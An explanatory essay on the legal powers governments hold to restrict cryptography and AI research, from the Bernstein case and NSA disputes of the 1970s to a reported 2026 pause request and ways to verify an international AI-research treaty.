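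Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student at the University of California, Berkeley, challenged the government's licensing rules for encryption software in 1995, after the State Department told him he needed a license to publish an encryption program he had written. A district court ruled that source code is speech and that the licensing system was an unconstitutional prior restraint. In 1999 a panel of the federal appeals court agreed, 2–1, objecting that the system gave officials almost unlimited discretion and did not provide for prompt review by a court.

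Bernstein's victory did not become a lasting precedent. The appeals court withdrew the panel's decision so that a larger group of judges could rehear the case, but the government relaxed its rules before the rehearing. A judge dismissed the rest of the lawsuit in 2003. In a similar case, *Junger v. Daley* (2000), another appeals court held that the First Amendment protects source code, but that the government may still regulate code if it has strong enough reasons, partly because code also does things when a computer runs it.

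### The dispute over cryptography in the 1970s

Universities began producing important work on encryption in the 1970s, and the NSA worried that this work would help foreign governments protect their messages. In April 1977, two NSA officials told the NSF that a presidential directive gave their agency "control" over cryptographic work. The NSF's lawyers had already looked for such a rule and found none. The officials then said they would have to get a law passed, but the NSF did agree to let NSA experts review grant proposals.

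That year Joseph Meyer, an NSA employee who gave only his home address, warned the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers that papers at its coming symposium might violate export law. A Senate committee later found that he had acted on his own. The symposium went ahead, with professors presenting some of their students' papers so that the universities' lawyers would support the speakers. The government took no action.

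George Davida, a professor at the University of Wisconsin–Milwaukee, invented an encryption device, and an affiliated foundation applied for a patent on it in October 1977. Six months later, the patent office formally ordered him not to disclose the device's principles to anyone except federal agents. According to Wallerstein, the office did not explain the order, say how long it would last or tell him whether he could appeal. Officials lifted it in June 1978, after public protests. Bremer, writing for the applicants, said in *Letter from Howard W. Bremer to Reagan Scurlock* (1978) that they had not used the formal remedies. Pressure from the university's administration had apparently been enough.

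Three engineers in Seattle received a similar order that year for an inexpensive voice scrambler. *Newly Unclassified NSA Document on Cryptography in the 1970s* (Schneier on Security, 2021) quotes a declassified NSA history, according to which Inman had decided to "err on the side of national security". Officials lifted this order in October. Neither case tested the law in court, so the government kept the power but learned that using it against academics caused problems.

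Inman then sought an agreement with researchers. The American Council on Education set up a group of mathematicians, computer scientists and university administrators, along with the NSA's chief lawyer. The group rejected compulsory review, partly because, without security clearances, its members could not judge how much secrecy was necessary. In 1981 it proposed a trial of voluntary review, with no obligation to accept the result. Authors would send papers on cryptography to the NSA when they submitted them to a journal, and the agency would explain any requested changes as far as it could. Authors who disagreed could go to a committee of five, two chosen by the NSA's director and three by the president's science adviser.

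Davida was the group's only dissenter. He doubted that anyone could separate basic research from knowledge that applied directly to real systems, and he feared that a voluntary scheme would lead to a compulsory one. By 1982 the NSA had reviewed about 46 papers under the voluntary scheme and raised concerns about two, both of which it resolved with the authors. But the NSA worried that a "blockbuster" paper could slip through, because journals were considering the papers while the agency reviewed them.

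The scheme never became law and did not last as a general practice. *Public Cryptography, Arms Export Controls, and the First Amendment*, a law review article, concluded that the scheme had failed. In 1989 Xerox submitted a paper by its researcher Ralph Merkle on new encryption methods, and the NSA asked the company not to publish it. Xerox, which had large government contracts, complied. But one of the paper's reviewers gave a copy to an activist, who put it on the internet.

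Even the mild early results would be hard to repeat in AI. Wallerstein pointed out that cryptography then had only a few dozen researchers, who published fewer than 100 papers a year, and that the NSA understood the subject as well as they did. NeurIPS alone now receives thousands of papers a year, and no government agency has comparable expertise across the field.

### How the powers apply to AI findings

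The table shows how these powers apply to a university paper on a new way to attack AI models, a company's secret training method, and an encryption weakness found by a company's AI model.

| Power | University paper | Secret training method | Weakness in encryption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classification | Only if the government has an interest in the work | Same | Same |
| Atomic Energy Act | No | No | No |
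| Secrecy order | Only if the university seeks a patent | Only if the company seeks one | Only if the company seeks one |
| Export controls | Usually exempt | Possible, if the rules list the method | Possible until publication |
| Funding conditions | Yes, if the grant includes them | Only through a government contract | Only through a government contract |
| Prior restraint by a court | Very unlikely | Very unlikely | Conceivable for a practical attack |

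The government's best opportunity to restrict publication of a university paper comes before the work starts, when it writes the terms of a grant. Once a privately funded team has finished a paper, officials can do little except ask for changes or go to court.

Companies already keep their best training methods secret, so the government would usually care more about who else receives them than about publication. It could use export controls for that, though the Commerce Department would first have to describe a method precisely enough to add it to its control list. If a company decided to publish, a judge would probably not stop it, because Stewart's test requires direct and immediate damage. The feared harm is faster AI progress, which would depend on what other developers did over months or years.

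A practical attack on the encryption that banks use would come closest to meeting that test. But Congress has passed no equivalent of the Atomic Energy Act for such findings, and the government would have to prove that the danger was imminent. That would be difficult because the government itself said that the weaknesses found in 2026 posed no "immediate and widespread threat". Even if the NSA had already discovered the same weakness and classified its own work, the company's independent discovery would not automatically be classified.

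### Could any law compel the pause reported in 2026?

The reported request to pause AI research on cryptography goes further than a ban on publication, because it would stop the work before there was a paper, a patent application or an export. Democracy Now!'s *NSA Push to Nationalize AI Encryption Research Is Dangerous Threat to Speech* (2026) says it is unclear what legal authority the NSA has to impose restrictions.

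None of the powers described above clearly authorizes a general halt. Export controls come closest, since they could prevent a company from sharing unpublished codebreaking methods with foreign employees. That might slow its research considerably, but American employees could continue. The president also has emergency powers over dealings with foreigners, but the law that grants them exempts most informational materials and is poorly suited to restricting research inside an American company.

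The proposed security clearances raise the same problem. The government often requires clearances for work on its own sensitive projects but has rarely used them to restrict theoretical science, according to a Reuters article republished by Geo News. If a company accepted the requirement voluntarily, its researchers would sign agreements that courts can enforce, as they did in *Snepp*. Those agreements could create a legal duty that the government could not have imposed without them.

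Congress could pass a new law. The government can regulate dangerous experiments more easily than papers about them, and it already limits who may handle certain germs and toxins. But a codebreaking experiment consists mostly of mathematics and computer code. The companies would argue that banning it restricts speech, and the government would reply that it was regulating the use of powerful computers. No court has decided this question for AI research.

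#### Pressure without a law

The government can often get AI companies to comply without legal authority. The companies want contracts, favorable regulation and information about threats, and have reason to fear losing them. VandeHei reports that the administration has "rejected or pulled back several models" through its largely hidden scrutiny of unreleased systems. A company may also agree with the request. Sam Altman has publicly supported the government's authority over codebreaking research.

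Officials may try to persuade companies to suppress speech, but they may not threaten them. The Supreme Court confirmed this unanimously in *National Rifle Association v. Vullo* (2024), which concerned a state official who allegedly pressed insurers to stop doing business with a gun-rights group. Yet a company that cooperates willingly will not sue, and an outsider may be unable to show that the government caused the restriction. For a similar reason, the Court dismissed *Murthy v. Missouri* (2024), a case about government pressure on social media companies.

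The First Amendment also restrains governments, not companies, so a cryptographer whom Claude refuses to help has no constitutional claim against Anthropic. Grubbs fears that the NSA could use such company rules to gain the control over cryptography that it failed to gain by law. Reporters and courts can examine a statute or a formal order, but a private request to a company leaves much less to challenge.

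In *The Government Should Not Restrict AI Encryption Research*, Castro (2026) argues from history that outsiders need the freedom to check the government's work. In 1993 the Clinton administration proposed the Clipper Chip, an encryption device whose keys the government would hold. Matt Blaze, who later published the attack on master-keyed locks, found a serious flaw in the chip, and the administration eventually abandoned the plan. The NSA also influenced a standard for generating cryptographic keys, which NIST withdrew after leaked documents exposed the NSA's efforts to weaken encryption. Under the reported proposals, only people approved by the government might be able to do the most sensitive work of this kind.

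### Britain, the European Union and China

Britain has no equivalent of the First Amendment, so Parliament could forbid publication more easily than Congress could. British courts can block publication, but they must weigh doing so against the right to free expression in the Human Rights Act. British officials can also keep a patent application secret. The Export Control Act 2002 protects scientists' ordinary communication about their research, unless the government shows that restricting it is necessary.

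The European Union leaves national security mainly to its member states. Its export rules exempt basic scientific research and information already in the public domain, and its AI Act does not apply to systems built solely for scientific research. The EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights protects scientific freedom, but governments can limit that freedom by law for sufficiently important reasons.

China has the broadest powers of the three. Its state secrets law covers science and technology, and officials have wide discretion over what counts as secret. Under rules from 2021, companies must report software flaws in their products to the government within two days, and researchers normally may not publish details before a fix is available. They also may not share undisclosed flaws with foreign organizations other than the product's maker. The NSA is reportedly considering a comparable right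 to see important codebreaking findings first, though in a much narrower field.

### Verifying a treaty

One country's restrictions do not bind researchers elsewhere, so some people who fear superintelligent AI want an international agreement to halt its development. Scher, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, asks how governments could verify compliance with a ban on certain AI research under such a treaty. He lists 28 possible methods in four groups, according to what each method targets.

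| Target | Examples | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Secret projects | Rewards for whistleblowers, spying, searches under international warrants | Small data centers are hard to find |
| Organizations known to do advanced AI research | Resident auditors, automated checks of code, review of plans and papers | Inspectors must be sure they see all the code |
| AI chips that their owners have declared | Review of training runs, lists of approved models | Undeclared chips escape the checks |
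| The spread of tools and knowledge | Better security for algorithms, limits on AI that can do AI research | A valuable idea may be short and easy to leak |

Many of these methods have precedents. Regulators have stationed inspectors at every US nuclear power plant since 1978. The US Securities and Exchange Commission pays whistleblowers 10% to 30% of the penalties it collects with their help, and has paid over $2 billion since 2010. Scher suggests that a treaty could also offer asylum to whistleblowers and their families. He cites the Atomic Energy Act and the Invention Secrecy Act as models for review before publication.

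Scher regards secret data centers as the hardest problem. Many useful experiments need only a few chips, and he knows of no way to find every group of chips that small. Large-scale tests are easier to detect. A secret project now also needs rare experts. There are perhaps tens of thousands of them worldwide, and governments could watch them. If AI systems learn to do the research themselves, a secret project will no longer need these experts, only chips.

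A ban might still discourage most people. Scher guesses that making the research illegal would reduce the total effort to between 1% and 10% of its earlier level, since companies and investors usually avoid breaking the law, but he calls the figure speculative. It also measures effort rather than danger, and a secret government program might account for much of the remaining research.

The objections on grounds of liberty are at least as serious. Scher's list includes monitoring software on researchers' computers, sting operations and lie detectors, which scientists have not shown to be reliable for screening. He warns that governments could use such methods for political repression, excessive surveillance or the suppression of legitimate research. Using an automated system that searches a company's code and reports only violations could reduce these risks, as could requiring an international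 judge to approve each search. But even strong inspection powers may go unused. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets its members demand inspections at short notice, but none has ever done so.

The Supreme Court made clear in *Reid v. Covert* (1957) that a treaty does not free the US government from the Constitution. American courts would probably judge a treaty's review of papers by the standards the Justice Department used in 1978, which were precise guidelines and fair procedures. Scher deliberately leaves open which research to restrict and acknowledges that predicting the effects of research is inherently difficult. A ban on "research that advances AI capabilities" would be far too vague. The researchers who described induction heads, for example, could not have known whether they needed permission, because their finding was about how existing models work and only later helped others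 design new ones.
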